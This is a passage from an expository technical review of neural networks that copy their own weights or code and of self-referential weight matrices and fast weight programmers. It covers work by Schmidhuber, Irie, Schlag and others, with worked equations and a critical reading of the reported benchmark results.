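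These networks were parts of a larger one, which Illium and colleagues call an organism network. It is laid out like an ordinary network, but a small value-fed network replaces each weight and learns to multiply its input by a fixed number. Each small network must therefore learn both to copy itself and to act as a weight. On the addition task, all of them learned to do both. On MNIST digits reduced to 15 by 15 pixels, the whole network classified over 80 per cent of the test images correctly, but only about a quarter of the small networks could copy themselves.

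Most of the small networks that could copy themselves were attached to pixels near the edge of the image, which are usually blank. Removing all the copiers left accuracy on the digit task almost unchanged, whereas removing the other networks destroyed it. This split between copying and classifying may be partly due to the training schedule, which Illium and colleagues had changed to favour classification. The number of copiers was still rising slowly when training ended.

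*Self-Replication Goals* (2021), from the same group, found that a second task did not hinder copying, and even stabilised it, when the network had separate inputs and outputs for each task. Chang and Lipson's digit network also had separate inputs and outputs, so they can't fully explain the difference, and the tasks probably mattered more. The 2021 study's second task was basic arithmetic, which needs much the same multiplication as passing a value through the network, whereas Chang and Lipson's network had to store thousands of values and recognise digits with the same weights.

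Explicit training on copying may not be necessary in the value-fed scheme. In *Social Neural Network Soups with Surprise Minimization*, Zorn, Illium and colleagues (2023) simulated populations of ten networks with 26 weights each. One network could "attack" another by taking in its weights and overwriting them with its own outputs. The researchers trained the networks to predict the results of these attacks rather than to copy themselves. A few early attacks were enough to make the whole population's weights grow without limit. When the researchers added a network that attacked the others but never changed itself, the population reached a stability that had previously required training on copying.

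This may be less surprising than it sounds, because an attack's effect is easiest to predict when the attack leaves the weights unchanged, and a network that takes weight values as input and leaves them unchanged is copying its input.

### Can the copies copy?

A low copying loss describes one generation. Write $F(\theta)$ for the weights that a network with weights $\theta$ predicts, as in the fixed-point equation, and $e = F(\theta) - \theta$ for its copying error. If a program installs the predicted weights in a new network, the copying error of that network is

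$$F(\theta + e) - F(\theta) \approx J e$$

where $J$ is the matrix of rates at which the predictions change when the weights change. If $J$ shrinks the error, each generation copies more accurately than the one before. If $J$ enlarges it, a network with a very low loss can have offspring that copy badly and descendants that cannot copy at all. Chang and Lipson's loss contains no term for this, which is one reason why a good quine in their sense need not found a lineage.

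Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev took up this problem in 2021 in a paper on "recursively fertile" replicators, meaning ones whose copies can replicate in turn. As Illium and colleagues describe the method, it uses a "sink loss", which trains the network to output the copy that a slightly altered neighbour produces, rather than its own weights. This encourages the copies to vary, which is useful if the aim is evolution, because selection cannot act on identical copies.

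Norton distinguishes more sharply between trained and constructed replicators, arguing that a trained network which outputs approximate weights loses information in every generation. The loss is real, since the original values can't be recovered from the copies, but the copies don't necessarily get steadily worse at copying. In the two-weight network with a logistic output, regeneration converges to an exact quine from any starting point, even though the original weights are lost. Whether something similar can happen in a large network without its weights ending at zero is still an open question, and no experiment described above settles it.

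Norton's hand-built networks can copy themselves reliably. Norton added random noise to the sums inside the units of the 17,598-unit computer while it was outputting its own weights. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the computer failed after 143 bytes. Norton then replaced every unit with three copies, each of which read all three copies of its inputs, so that two correct copies outvoted a wrong one. This version completed its output even with a standard deviation of 0.25. Trained quines have no comparable way of correcting errors, because their weights can take any value within a continuous range and a slightly wrong weight can't be distinguished from a correct one.

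### Copying with outside help

These results strengthen Schmidgall's objection that neural quines depend on training and copying machinery they do not produce. Every known replicator relies on some outside help, so needing it does not disqualify a neural quine. But Chang and Lipson's best network needed an epoch of training between regenerations to keep its weights from going to zero. Retraining a network every generation contributes much more to keeping the lineage alive than collecting its outputs and installing them in a new network.

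Schmidgall's alternative is a network that outputs the text of the program that trains it. The network is an LSTM, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps. It has two layers of 64 cells, and each output forms part of the next input. The program starts its successor only when the copy is correct, so errors cannot accumulate across generations, which is an advantage over copying weights.

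In a second experiment, each program started two successors with small random changes to the learning rate and the size of the network. At most 16 programs could run at once, and a new one replaced the oldest, so programs that trained slowly risked being removed before they reproduced. Training speed was not an explicit goal, but programs that trained faster left more descendants. Over 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 to 41 seconds. The learning rate rose from 0.001 to about 0.015, and the average number of hidden units rose from 16 to 31.

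These programs depended on a supervising program that counted them and ended the oldest, and on an operating system to run them, although Schmidgall describes them as independent of any central organisation. A program could also copy itself without a neural network, by writing the stored source code that keeps the copies exact directly to a new file. Schmidgall concedes that computers can replicate programs trivially by copying memory, but justifies the experiment by its possible uses in evolution, self-repair and self-improvement.

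Some recent work uses the term "self-replicating" for systems in which the networks do even less of the copying. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, from October 2026, each living cell in a grid has its own small network, which reads the neighbouring cells and outputs the cell's next state. A new cell can come to life only if it inherits a network. The networks' outputs affect where life spreads, but no network has to produce a description of itself, because it doesn't output weights.

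## How can a network rewrite its own weights while it runs?

A neural quine needs a separate program to install the weights it outputs. For a network to rewrite its weights while it runs, its wiring has to turn some of its activations into weight changes. Schmidhuber found a way to do this in the early 1990s, but it took so much computation that it was hard to use. The modern version takes much less computation and uses a different mechanism, which researchers had developed as a form of short-term memory.

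### An address for every connection

The idea goes back to a technical report of November 1992, and the fullest account of it is Schmidhuber's *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* (1993). The network is recurrent, meaning that its activations at one time step feed into the next. To read a weight, as described earlier, the network outputs its binary address on "analysing" units and receives its value through a special input unit, val. To change a weight, it outputs an address on a second set of units, the "modifying" units, and the size of the change on one further unit, Δ. In symbols:

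$$\mathrm{val}(t+1) = \sum_{i,j} g\!\left(\lVert \mathrm{ana}(t) - \mathrm{adr}(w_{ij})\rVert^2\right) w_{ij}(t)$$

$$w_{ij}(t+1) = w_{ij}(t) + \Delta(t)\, g\!\left(\lVert \mathrm{mod}(t) - \mathrm{adr}(w_{ij})\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{ana}(t)$ and $\mathrm{mod}(t)$ are the activations of the analysing and modifying units at time $t$, and $\mathrm{adr}(w_{ij})$ is the address of the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$. The function $g$ equals 1 when an address matches exactly and drops quickly towards 0 as the distance grows.

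If the weights at addresses 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 2, −1, 3 and 0.5, and $g(z) = e^{-5z}$, then analysing units that output 0.9 and 0.1 give a val of about 2.76. The nearest address is 10, so $g$ multiplies the 3 by 0.90 and adds only a little under 2 per cent of the weights at 00 and 11. If the modifying units output exactly 1 and 0 and Δ is 0.1, the 3 becomes 3.1, and the weights at 00 and 11 each rise by less than 0.001.

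A sharper $g$ would reduce this leakage. But Schmidhuber wanted to train the network by gradient descent, which works only if a slight change in an address unit's output slightly changes the result. An exact lookup would return the same weight for an output of 0.91 as for 0.90, so the gradient would be zero.

Handling one weight at a time avoids the size problem that neural quines face. With binary addresses, doubling the number of connections requires only one more analysing unit and one more modifying unit. For example, a network with 7 input units and 30 others has 1,110 connections if every unit connects to each of the 30. Eleven binary digits provide 2,048 addresses, so 11 analysing units and 11 modifying units are enough to address every connection. One more unit outputs Δ, which leaves seven of the 30 for the task itself. The 1,110 connections include those leading into the 22 address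 units, so the network can also change how it selects which weights to change.

The network also has special input units, one for each ordinary output, that receive the difference between the desired output and the actual one a step after the network produces it. Given enough hidden units and enough time steps per input, such a network can carry out any calculation that a digital computer with limited memory could finish in a fixed number of cycles. That includes calculating weight changes from weights and errors, so in principle the network could run a learning algorithm on itself. Because that algorithm would consist of weights, the network could alter it too.

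### Why it remained a thought experiment

Schmidhuber proposed using gradient descent to find initial weights that make good use of the special units. The network starts each training sequence from these weights and may change them as it runs. At the end of the sequence, the training program uses the gradient of the total squared error to correct the initial weights, and discards the network's final weights. Over many sequences, training should favour initial weights that lead the network to change its own weights in ways that reduce the error.

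This calculation takes a lot of computation, because any initial weight may affect any later weight. The training program has to track a derivative for every such pair, or $n^2$ derivatives for $n$ connections. The network with 1,110 connections needs about 1.2 million of them, and one with the 20,100 weights of Chang and Lipson's quine would need 404 million. Updating a derivative involves every digit of an address, so the computing time per step grows in proportion to $n^2 \log n$. The abstract of *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* gives a far lower figure, $n \log n$, but Schmidhuber's derivation in the same paper ends with $n^2 \log n$.

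Schmidhuber also expected training to get stuck in the many local minima of an unusually complicated error function. These could arise because a small change in an initial weight can make the modifying units address and change a different weight, which alters everything that follows.

Given these difficulties, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change Algorithm* (Schmidhuber, 1993) left experiments for future work. The 1993 papers show that the architecture can implement a learning algorithm that the network itself runs and improves, but they give no evidence that gradient descent would find one.

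Schmidhuber wrote that "there is no way of making everything adaptive", because some rule must keep favouring algorithms that lead to good results, and the system must not be able to change it. He was less satisfied with discarding the final weights after each sequence. One remedy would be to keep them if they did better in a test than the best weights so far. He would have preferred a system that learned from a single continuous stream of input and divided it into useful sequences itself, but he had not yet built one.

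### Slow weights that write fast weights

Schmidhuber knew of no evidence that brains can address single synapses. People seem to change their synapses only indirectly, for instance by creating "keys" and "entries" to associate. Schmidhuber had already described an artificial system that changes weights without addressing them one by one in *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories* (1992), where one network learns to produce weight changes for another. The first network's slow weights stay fixed after training, while the second's fast weights change with every input. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, call such a pair a fast weight programmer because the slow network in effect programs the fast one.

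Researchers had combined slow and fast weights before 1991. In 1987, for example, Hinton and Plaut trained a network in which each connection had a slow weight and a fast weight, with different learning rates. But according to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), no network before 1991 had learned by gradient descent to compute the changes to fast weights.

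Rewriting weights during a run appealed to researchers partly because it gave the network more storage. A layer of 100 units has 100 activations, but the connections between two such layers have 10,000 weights, each of which can store something about earlier inputs. In Schmidhuber's *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (1991), fast weights tie the name of a variable to its content for as long as the task requires.

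The size obstacle returns here, because the slow network would need an output for each of those 10,000 fast weights. Instead, it usually outputs two short lists, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and changes the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ by $v_i k_j$. This grid of products is called the outer product of $v$ and $k$, written $v k^\top$. Two lists of 100 numbers are enough to change all 10,000 weights, but the changes are not independent, since every row of the grid is a multiple of the same key.

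In the simplest version, the slow network multiplies the input $x_t$ by three slow matrices to get a key, a value and a query $q_t$. The fast matrix $W$, which starts at zero, then changes and produces the output $y_t$:

$$k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t, \qquad q_t = W_Q x_t$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = W_t q_t$$

A fast matrix with a single row shows how this works as a memory. Storing the value 4 under the key [1, 0] turns the row [0, 0] into [4, 0]. Storing 7 under the key [0, 1] then gives [4, 7]. The query [1, 0] multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 0, so it returns 4, and the query [0, 1] returns 7.

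The slow weights never change, but they can implement a learning algorithm. Irie and Gershman describe a construction by von Oswald and colleagues in which slow weights, set by hand, make the fast weights carry out a step of gradient descent. In a simplified version, each input consists of a number and its correct answer, and the slow weights pass on the number as the key and the answer as the value. Suppose the correct answer is always twice the number, and the network receives 0.6 with 1.2 and then 0.8 with 1.6. The single fast weight becomes 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2, so for a new number, 3, the network returns 6. One step of gradient descent on the same two examples, starting from a weight of zero with a learning rate of 1, gives the same weight. Like Schmidhuber's 1993 design, this construction depends on feedback, here the correct answers in the input.

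### Correcting a stored value

Adding values works badly when the network needs to replace one. If the row is [4, 7] and the value under the key [1, 0] should now be 6, the additive rule produces [10, 7]. Looking up that key then returns 10, the sum of the old and new values, instead of 6.

Schlag and colleagues replaced the additive rule with the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff had introduced in 1960 as a way of training networks. It first looks up the value currently stored under the key, written $\bar v_t$, and then writes only the difference:

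$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1} k_t, \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} + r_t\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\, k_t^\top$$

The slow network sets the rate $r_t$ between 0 and 1 for each input. In the example, the old value is 4 and the difference is 2. A rate of 1 gives [6, 7], so a lookup returns 6, and a rate of 0.5 gives [5, 7]. Schlag and colleagues compare this with a rule that Peng and colleagues proposed at about the same time, which shrinks the whole matrix before adding the new value. At a rate of 0.5, that rule gives [5, 3.5]. Both rules store 5 under [1, 0], but the rule from Peng and colleagues also halves the unrelated value under [0, 1].

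The delta rule leaves other values unchanged only when their keys are at right angles to the one in use, and a matrix with two columns allows only two keys at right angles to each other. Suppose the network stores the value 3 under a third key, [0.6, 0.8], when the row is [4, 7]. The lookup returns 8, the difference is −5, and at a rate of 1 the row becomes [1, 3]. The third key now returns 3, but the first two return 1 and 3 instead of 4 and 7. A fast matrix can therefore hold only as many fully separate values as it has columns, and after that the network must overwrite some of what it has stored to add more.

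Irie and Gershman describe the delta rule as a step of gradient descent on half the squared error, $\tfrac12 \lVert v_t - W k_t\rVert^2$. For the row [4, 7], the key [1, 0] and the new value 6, the error is 2, so the loss falls at a rate of 2 as the first weight increases. A step with a learning rate of 0.5 raises that weight by 1, to 5, as above. The forward pass therefore includes a calculation normally done during training. The slow network supplies the learning rate and the training example, which consists of a key and a value.

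### Weights or memory?

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, do something closely related. Their attention layers compute a key, a value and a query for each piece of text and keep all the keys and values. They then compare the current query with every key, use the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and return the weighted average of the values.

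Without the softmax, attention is equivalent to the additive rule. Suppose the network has stored the value 4 under the key [1, 0] and 7 under [0, 1], and the query is [0.5, 0.5]. The query scores 0.5 against each key, so attention returns 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 7 = 5.5. Multiplying the fast row [4, 7] by the query also gives 5.5. Schlag and colleagues show that the two methods agree for any keys, values and queries. However, the list of keys and values grows with every input, while the fast matrix stays the same size. An ordinary transformer has to keep the list because softmax breaks the equivalence.

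So for some networks, there is no fact about whether an input changes the weights or is added to a memory, because an engineer can program the same network either way and get the same outputs. Irie and Gershman describe the fast matrix both as weights and as the state of a recurrent network, which one could write as an ordinary list of activations. The claim that a network "rewrites its weights as it runs" may therefore mean only that it stores its input. A more informative question is whether the changes affect how the network makes later changes. In a single layer of the fast weight programmer above, they do not, because the slow weights determine every key, value and rate from the input alone.

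### One matrix for both jobs

To make the slow weights changeable too, one could add a third network that programs them. Irie, Schlag and others had built such a network in 2021, but the network at the top of any such hierarchy still has fixed weights. The self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) of Irie and colleagues does away with the hierarchy by using one matrix as both programmer and program. At each step, the matrix first multiplies the input to produce four things, an output $y_t$, a key $k_t$, a query $q_t$ and a number $\beta_t$ that sets the learning rate:

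$$[\,y_t,\; k_t,\; q_t,\; \beta_t\,] = W_{t-1}\, x_t$$

The key and the query then go through a function $\phi$, such as softmax, that makes their entries positive and scales them to add up to 1. (In the game-playing experiments, the input goes through $\phi$ as well.) The same matrix multiplies each of the two processed lists, which amounts to looking up two values in itself:

$$\bar v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(k_t), \qquad v_t = W_{t-1}\,\phi(q_t)$$

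The first is the value now stored under the key, and the second is the value that should replace it. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns $\beta_t$ into a rate between 0 and 1, and the delta rule does the rest:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(v_t - \bar v_t)\,\phi(k_t)^\top$$

In a fast weight programmer, the query retrieves the output. The SRWM instead takes its output directly from the first multiplication and uses the query to retrieve the new value. The matrix could not output that value directly, because the value needs one entry for each row and each number the matrix outputs takes up a row. The value alone would use every row, leaving none for the output, the key or the rate. A query needs only one entry for each column.

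Suppose a matrix has two columns and one of its rows is [1, 0]. The processed key is [0.5, 0.5], the processed query is [0.9, 0.1] and the rate is 0.5. The row's value is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5 under the key and 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9 under the query. Multiplying the difference, 0.4, by the rate gives 0.2. Multiplying 0.2 by the key gives a change of [0.1, 0.1], so the new row is [1.1, 0.1].

With two inputs and one output, the whole matrix has six rows. The table shows weights that produce this key, query and rate (after rounding) from the input [1, 0], and also shows those weights after the update.

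| Row produces | Weights before | Result for input [1, 0] | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | [1, 0] | 1 | [1.1, 0.1] |
| Key, first entry | [0, 0] | 0 | [0, 0] |
| Key, second entry | [0, 2] | 0 | [−0.2, 1.8] |
| Query, first entry | [2.2, 0] | 2.2 | [2.42, 0.22] |
| Query, second entry | [0, 0] | 0 | [0, 0] |
| Rate | [0, 1] | 0 | [−0.1, 0.9] |

If the same input arrives again, the output is 1.1 instead of 1. The processed key is now about [0.55, 0.45], the query about [0.92, 0.08] and the rate 0.475. The first update has therefore changed the key, query and rate used in the second, even though the input is the same. This doesn't happen in a fast weight programmer.

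It also makes the delta rule behave oddly. In the example, the value under the key rises from 0.5 to 0.6, as it should. But the value under the query comes from the same row, so it rises too, from 0.9 to 1.0, and the gap between them stays at 0.4. Each update multiplies the gap by $1 + r\,\phi(k)\cdot(\phi(q)-\phi(k))$, where $r$ is the rate, and this factor can be above or below 1. Neural quines have a similar problem, because correcting a weight changes the value it has to match. Here, though, the goal is to improve later outputs, not to close the gap, and nothing in the formula ensures that the updates do this.

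That has to come from training, which sets only the initial matrix $W_0$. Gradient descent runs the network on many sequences and adjusts $W_0$ so that the outputs are good after the matrix has changed itself, much as Schmidhuber proposed in 1993. His method needed a table of how every initial weight affects every later one. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, avoids this table by working backwards from the error through the sequence. A simple implementation stores the matrix from each step, so its memory use grows with the length of the sequence. For a matrix of 784 weights and a sequence of 50 steps, it stores 39,200 numbers, while the 1993 method stores 614,656 derivatives. Recomputing earlier matrices instead of storing them can save more memory.

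In their conference slides, Irie and colleagues call the older design "address based" to distinguish it from their own. With a sharply peaked $g$, Schmidhuber's network reads or changes one weight at a time. The SRWM can change every weight at once, but it cannot single one out. It also reads a mixture of weights. The value 0.5 in the example is the average of the weights 1 and 0, and many other pairs have the same average. If almost all of a processed key falls on one entry, the lookup returns something close to a whole column of actual weights. But the design doesn't require such keys, and the SRWM can change its weights without ever having their separate values among its activations.

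### What "all of itself" leaves out

Irie and colleagues write that the matrix can keep modifying all of itself as it runs. This is true of the numbers in the matrix, with some exceptions. A row whose entries are all equal, such as [0, 0] in the table, never changes, because every processed key and query retrieves the same value from it.

The matrix is also only part of a network. In the main experiments it replaces the attention layers, while the image-processing layers and the layers between the replaced ones keep fixed weights. Because the update formula is fixed, the matrix can produce a different key, query or rate but can't replace the delta rule with another rule, which Schmidhuber's network could do in principle. In the game-playing experiments the matrix returns to $W_0$ at the start of each episode, so its changes are lost, as they were in the 1993 design. Nothing checks while it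 runs whether its changes still serve the purpose of the training, and Irie and colleagues acknowledge that there is no guarantee they will over long periods.

A less obvious limit follows from the algebra. Both values in the update come from multiplying the old matrix, so the old matrix can be taken out as a factor. With a single rate $r_t$,

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\Big(I + r_t\,\big(\phi(q_t) - \phi(k_t)\big)\,\phi(k_t)^\top\Big)$$

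where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. In the worked example, the bracket is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.1 & 0.1 \\ -0.1 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying each row in the table by it gives the row in the last column. Every column of the new matrix is therefore a combination of the old columns. The set of all such combinations is called the column space, and no number of updates can make it grow.

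Two rows that start out proportional therefore stay in the same proportion after every update. In the table, the weights for the first entry of the query start out as 2.2 times the weights for the output. After the update they are [2.42, 0.22] and [1.1, 0.1], still a ratio of 2.2. The weights for the second entry of the key likewise remain twice the weights for the rate. This matrix could not do a task that required changing the output without changing the query.

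The limit is substantial at realistic sizes. In the model that Irie and colleagues trained on handwritten characters, each matrix handles 16 inputs and 16 outputs. With a single rate it would have 49 rows and 784 weights. Multiplying together the brackets from all the steps so far gives one 16-by-16 matrix, $P_t$, and

$$W_t = W_0 P_t$$

The 256 numbers in $P_t$ thus determine all 784 weights. The equation also means that a network could keep $W_0$ fixed, store $P_t$ as a separate memory, and produce the same output for every input. Described this way, $W_0$ is the SRWM's slow weights. The SRWM still differs from an ordinary fast weight programmer because $P_t$ affects the keys, queries and rates that determine the next change to $P_t$.

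Irie and colleagues in fact use four rates, one each for the parts of the matrix that produce the output, the query, the key and the rates themselves. This adds three rows to the matrix, one for each extra rate. Each part has its own bracket, with the same key and query but a different $r_t$. Rows in different parts that start out proportional therefore may not stay proportional. If the rate is 0.5 for the output and 0.25 for the query, the output row [1, 0] becomes [1.1, 0.1] as before, but the query row [2.2, 0] becomes [2.31, 0.11], which is not a multiple of it, so the column space of the whole matrix can change.

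The old limit still applies within each part, but it matters much less. The part that produces the output has 16 rows and 16 columns, and the updates have no proportions to preserve unless training happens to make some of its rows combinations of others. All four parts still change along the same key at every step, and only the sizes of the changes can be set separately. The trained networks may have made little use of even that separate control. In the game-playing experiments, all four rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, and if they had been equal, the single-rate limit would have applied in full.

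## Do networks with self-modifying weights perform better?

A self-modifying network may outperform a fixed one simply because it can store information about recent inputs. DeltaNet, the fast weight programmer that Schlag and colleagues built around the delta rule, is a fairer comparison because it can store this information too. Its slow weights stay fixed, whereas the SRWM can also change the weights that produce its updates. If the SRWM outperformed DeltaNet, that would suggest that a network benefits from changing how it learns as well as what it has stored.

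Irie and colleagues made this comparison in 2022, when they introduced the SRWM.

### New categories from a few examples

In few-shot image classification, a network learns new categories from a handful of examples. Each test uses five categories, numbered at random. The network receives one or five labelled images of each category, one image at a time, and then has to label a new image. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. Training on many such tests with other categories sets the initial weights, but only the network's own updates can store the new labels.

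| Test | DeltaNet (% correct) | SRWM (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot (handwritten characters), one example each | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet (photographs), one example each | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples each | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| FC100 (small photographs), five examples each | 43.2 | 44.5 |

The two networks did about equally well. The published margins of error are only 0.1 or 0.2 points, but they account only for the choice of test images, not for variation between training runs. Irie and colleagues note that this variation is large on these tasks, and that some runs never do better than chance. Differences of about one point in either direction are therefore hard to interpret. The SRWM did use fewer trained weights on Mini-ImageNet, 3.6 million against DeltaNet's 5.5 million.

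Neither kind of changing weight was essential here. An LSTM, which keeps its weights fixed and stores the examples in its activations, reached 46.6 and 59.0 per cent accuracy on the two Mini-ImageNet tests. But it needed twice as many training steps and often failed to learn at all.

### A change of task

Irie and colleagues expected the SRWM to be most useful when conditions change, because DeltaNet uses the same slow weights for every task. In their second experiment, the networks processed a stream of about 75 images from one dataset and then a stream from the other. They had to classify each image as it arrived and received the correct label one step later.

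When Omniglot came first, the SRWM scored 92.3 per cent on it and DeltaNet scored 92.2. After the switch to Mini-ImageNet, the SRWM scored 53.3 per cent and DeltaNet 50.4. Irie and colleagues present this second result as evidence that the SRWM adapts rapidly.

The results for the reverse order cast doubt on this explanation. The SRWM's lead on Mini-ImageNet was 2.8 points (53.5 per cent to 50.7) when that task came first, before any change of task, and 2.9 points when it came second, so the change can't explain the lead. The Omniglot results fit the explanation slightly better, since the SRWM's lead there was 0.1 points when Omniglot came first and 0.7 when it came second.

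It is still odd that the SRWM led on Mini-ImageNet in this experiment but not in the earlier one. Training on both datasets may have helped it. The SRWM could have learned to recognise the dataset from the first few images and adjust how it learns, which would give it a lead in either position. Or the lead may be luck, because training often got stuck in this experiment. Training both networks on Mini-ImageNet alone, still with delayed labels, would help to decide between these explanations, because the lead should disappear if it comes from handling two datasets.

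The SRWM may also simply have had more memory. Each layer in this experiment has 16 parallel parts, called heads. A DeltaNet head has a fast matrix of 256 weights, while an SRWM head can change all 832 of its weights. If the SRWM head's four learning rates were equal, 256 numbers would determine all of its changes, as explained earlier, but the rates can differ.

### Six games at once

The third experiment used ProcGen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. Irie and colleagues trained each network on 200 levels of six games and tested it on levels not used in training. The networks had the same vision layers but differed in the part after them. One control was an SRWM with its updates switched off. A score of 100 is roughly perfect.

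| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 22.5 | 16.4 |
| LSTM | 28.3 | 15.7 |
| SRWM without updates | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| SRWM | 34.6 | 20.0 |

The SRWM scored 4.7 points lower on new levels when its updates were switched off, which shows that changing the weights helped. But DeltaNet, whose slow weights are fixed, scored 3.3 points above the switched-off version, so the full SRWM led it by only 1.4 points. That lead is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, about 1.8, and each score comes from only three training runs. The SRWM was slightly ahead in five of the six games, so it may have a real advantage, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

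The game Bigfish shows the same pattern. An SRWM with self-modification switched off scored 15.8 on new levels when trained on Bigfish alone, but only 4.7 when trained on all six games. The full SRWM scored 9.0 when trained on all six, which Irie and colleagues attribute to its ability to adapt to each game, although DeltaNet scored 7.8 with the same training.

In another test, Irie and colleagues wiped the SRWM's weight changes every 50 steps instead of at the end of each game. Its score on new levels fell to 16.1, about the same as with no updates, so the changes have to build up over more than 50 steps to help. This test doesn't show whether the benefit comes from self-reference or from memory either, since regular wiping would probably harm any network that stores information in its weights.

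A smaller experiment by Irie and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of self-modification. It used four ProcGen games in which the player sees only a small area, so remembering earlier views helps. They compared an ordinary DeltaNet with one whose slow weights were an SRWM. Both had a fast memory and a similar number of trained weights, but only the second could change how it used that memory. Self-modification raised the score on training levels from 51.8 to 59.0. On new levels, the two networks scored almost the same (38.5 and 38.0).

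### Tasks that DeltaNet cannot learn

Some simple tasks on strings of symbols have a clear pass mark and leave less room for luck than games or photographs. *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2023) uses several of these tasks. In one, called parity, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is even. The training strings had up to about 50 symbols, and the harder test used strings of 51 to 100. A string counted as correct only if every answer was right.

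DeltaNet got 97.3 per cent of the short strings right but only 11.8 per cent of the long ones. The SRWM got all of them right. On two related tasks, recognising repetitions of "aa" and of "abab", DeltaNet scored zero even on short strings and the SRWM again scored 100 per cent. These are the best results from a search over many settings, so they show what each network can learn but not how reliably it does so.

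Parity is hard for DeltaNet because a 1 must turn an even count odd and an odd count even. But in a single DeltaNet layer, every 1 produces the same key, value and rate, so it always pushes the stored value towards the same target. In the SRWM, as explained earlier, a repeated input can have a different effect.

Ordinary recurrence is another remedy. Irie and colleagues also tested a DeltaNet in which each layer receives its own previous output along with the next input. Its slow weights stay fixed, but it too scored 100 per cent on all three tasks, as did an LSTM. In all the successful networks, the effect of an input depends on what the network has already stored.

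Part of DeltaNet's difficulty may even come from the limit on its learning rate. Suppose a stored number $w$ is 1 when the count is even and −1 when it is odd, and every 1 in the string writes the value 0 at rate $r$. The delta rule then replaces $w$ with

$$w + r(0 - w) = (1 - r)\,w$$

A rate of 2 would flip the number's sign, as parity requires. DeltaNet's logistic function keeps the rate below 1, so the number can only shrink. A version with a higher limit on the rate could represent parity with fixed slow weights and no recurrence.

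Another test isolates the benefit of the delta rule. The network checks whether brackets balance, but a special symbol cancels everything before it. A single-layer network with the additive rule got 41.1 per cent of the long strings right, while DeltaNet and the SRWM both got 100 per cent. The task requires overwriting stored information, which DeltaNet can already do.

### Learning without forgetting

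Networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network that controls its own weight changes could, in principle, learn to avoid overwriting the weights its old skills depend on. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023), Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber trained self-referential weight matrices (SRWMs) to do this.

In the simplest case, the network sees labelled images from task A and then from task B. Call its weights $W_A$ after the first task and $W_{AB}$ after both. The training loss has three parts:

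$$-\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_A) \;-\; \log p(y_B \mid x_B; W_{AB}) \;-\; \log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_{AB})$$

Each part of the loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the right label $y$ for a new image $x$. The first two parts reward the network for learning A and then B. The third penalises forgetting by testing the network on A again after it has learned B.

Networks trained without such an objective forgot earlier tasks. With it, the SRWM outperformed both hand-designed and earlier learned methods on Split-MNIST, which divides the digits into a series of smaller tasks. None of the methods in that comparison could store old images to practise on. On harder image collections, the approach did worse than methods that start from large pre-trained networks.

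This is good evidence that the training objective works, but it is little evidence about whether self-reference helps. An SRWM can change all of its weights whether or not its training penalises forgetting, yet it forgot without that penalty. Irie and colleagues also point out that their method could train any network that processes sequences, including one with fixed slow weights.

### How Hope differs from the SRWM

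*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Google, applies the idea to language models with over a billion weights. Its architecture, Hope, builds on Titans, an earlier design that stores recent text in the weights of a small network and keeps updating them as it processes more text. Titans uses fixed weights to produce the keys, values and learning rates for these updates, while Hope uses additional small networks whose weights also change.

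For each input $x_t$, four such networks, which Behrouz and colleagues call memories, produce a key $k_t$, a value $v_t$, a learning rate $\eta_t$ and a retention factor $\alpha_t$, which sets how much old content to keep. A fifth memory stores the content. Each memory also applies itself to $v_t$ to generate its own target, much as the SRWM looks up a new value in itself. If every memory is a single matrix $M$, the update for each is

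$$M_t = M_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) - \eta_t\big(M_{t-1}k_t - M_{t-1}v_t\big)k_t^\top$$

The old matrix can again come out as a factor:

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\Big(\alpha_t I + \eta_t\,(v_t - 2k_t)\,k_t^\top\Big)$$

This is close to the SRWM's formula with a single rate, $W_{t-1}\big(I + r_t(\phi(q_t) - \phi(k_t))\phi(k_t)^\top\big)$. Hope's value takes the place of the SRWM's query. The retention factor is new, and the 2 appears because Hope's rule subtracts the stored value one more time than the delta rule does. The same bracket multiplies all five memories, so stacking them vertically would give one large self-referential matrix, subject to the column-space limit described earlier.

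Hope itself avoids that limit because each of its memories is a two-layer network with an activation function. However, its update rule can change less often than the SRWM's. Hope processes text in chunks and calculates the keys, values and rates for a whole chunk from the memories as they stood when the chunk began. It can do these calculations in parallel, which makes it faster than the SRWM, which has to finish each update before it can calculate the next key. But changes to the memories that produce Hope's keys, values and rates take effect only in the next chunk.

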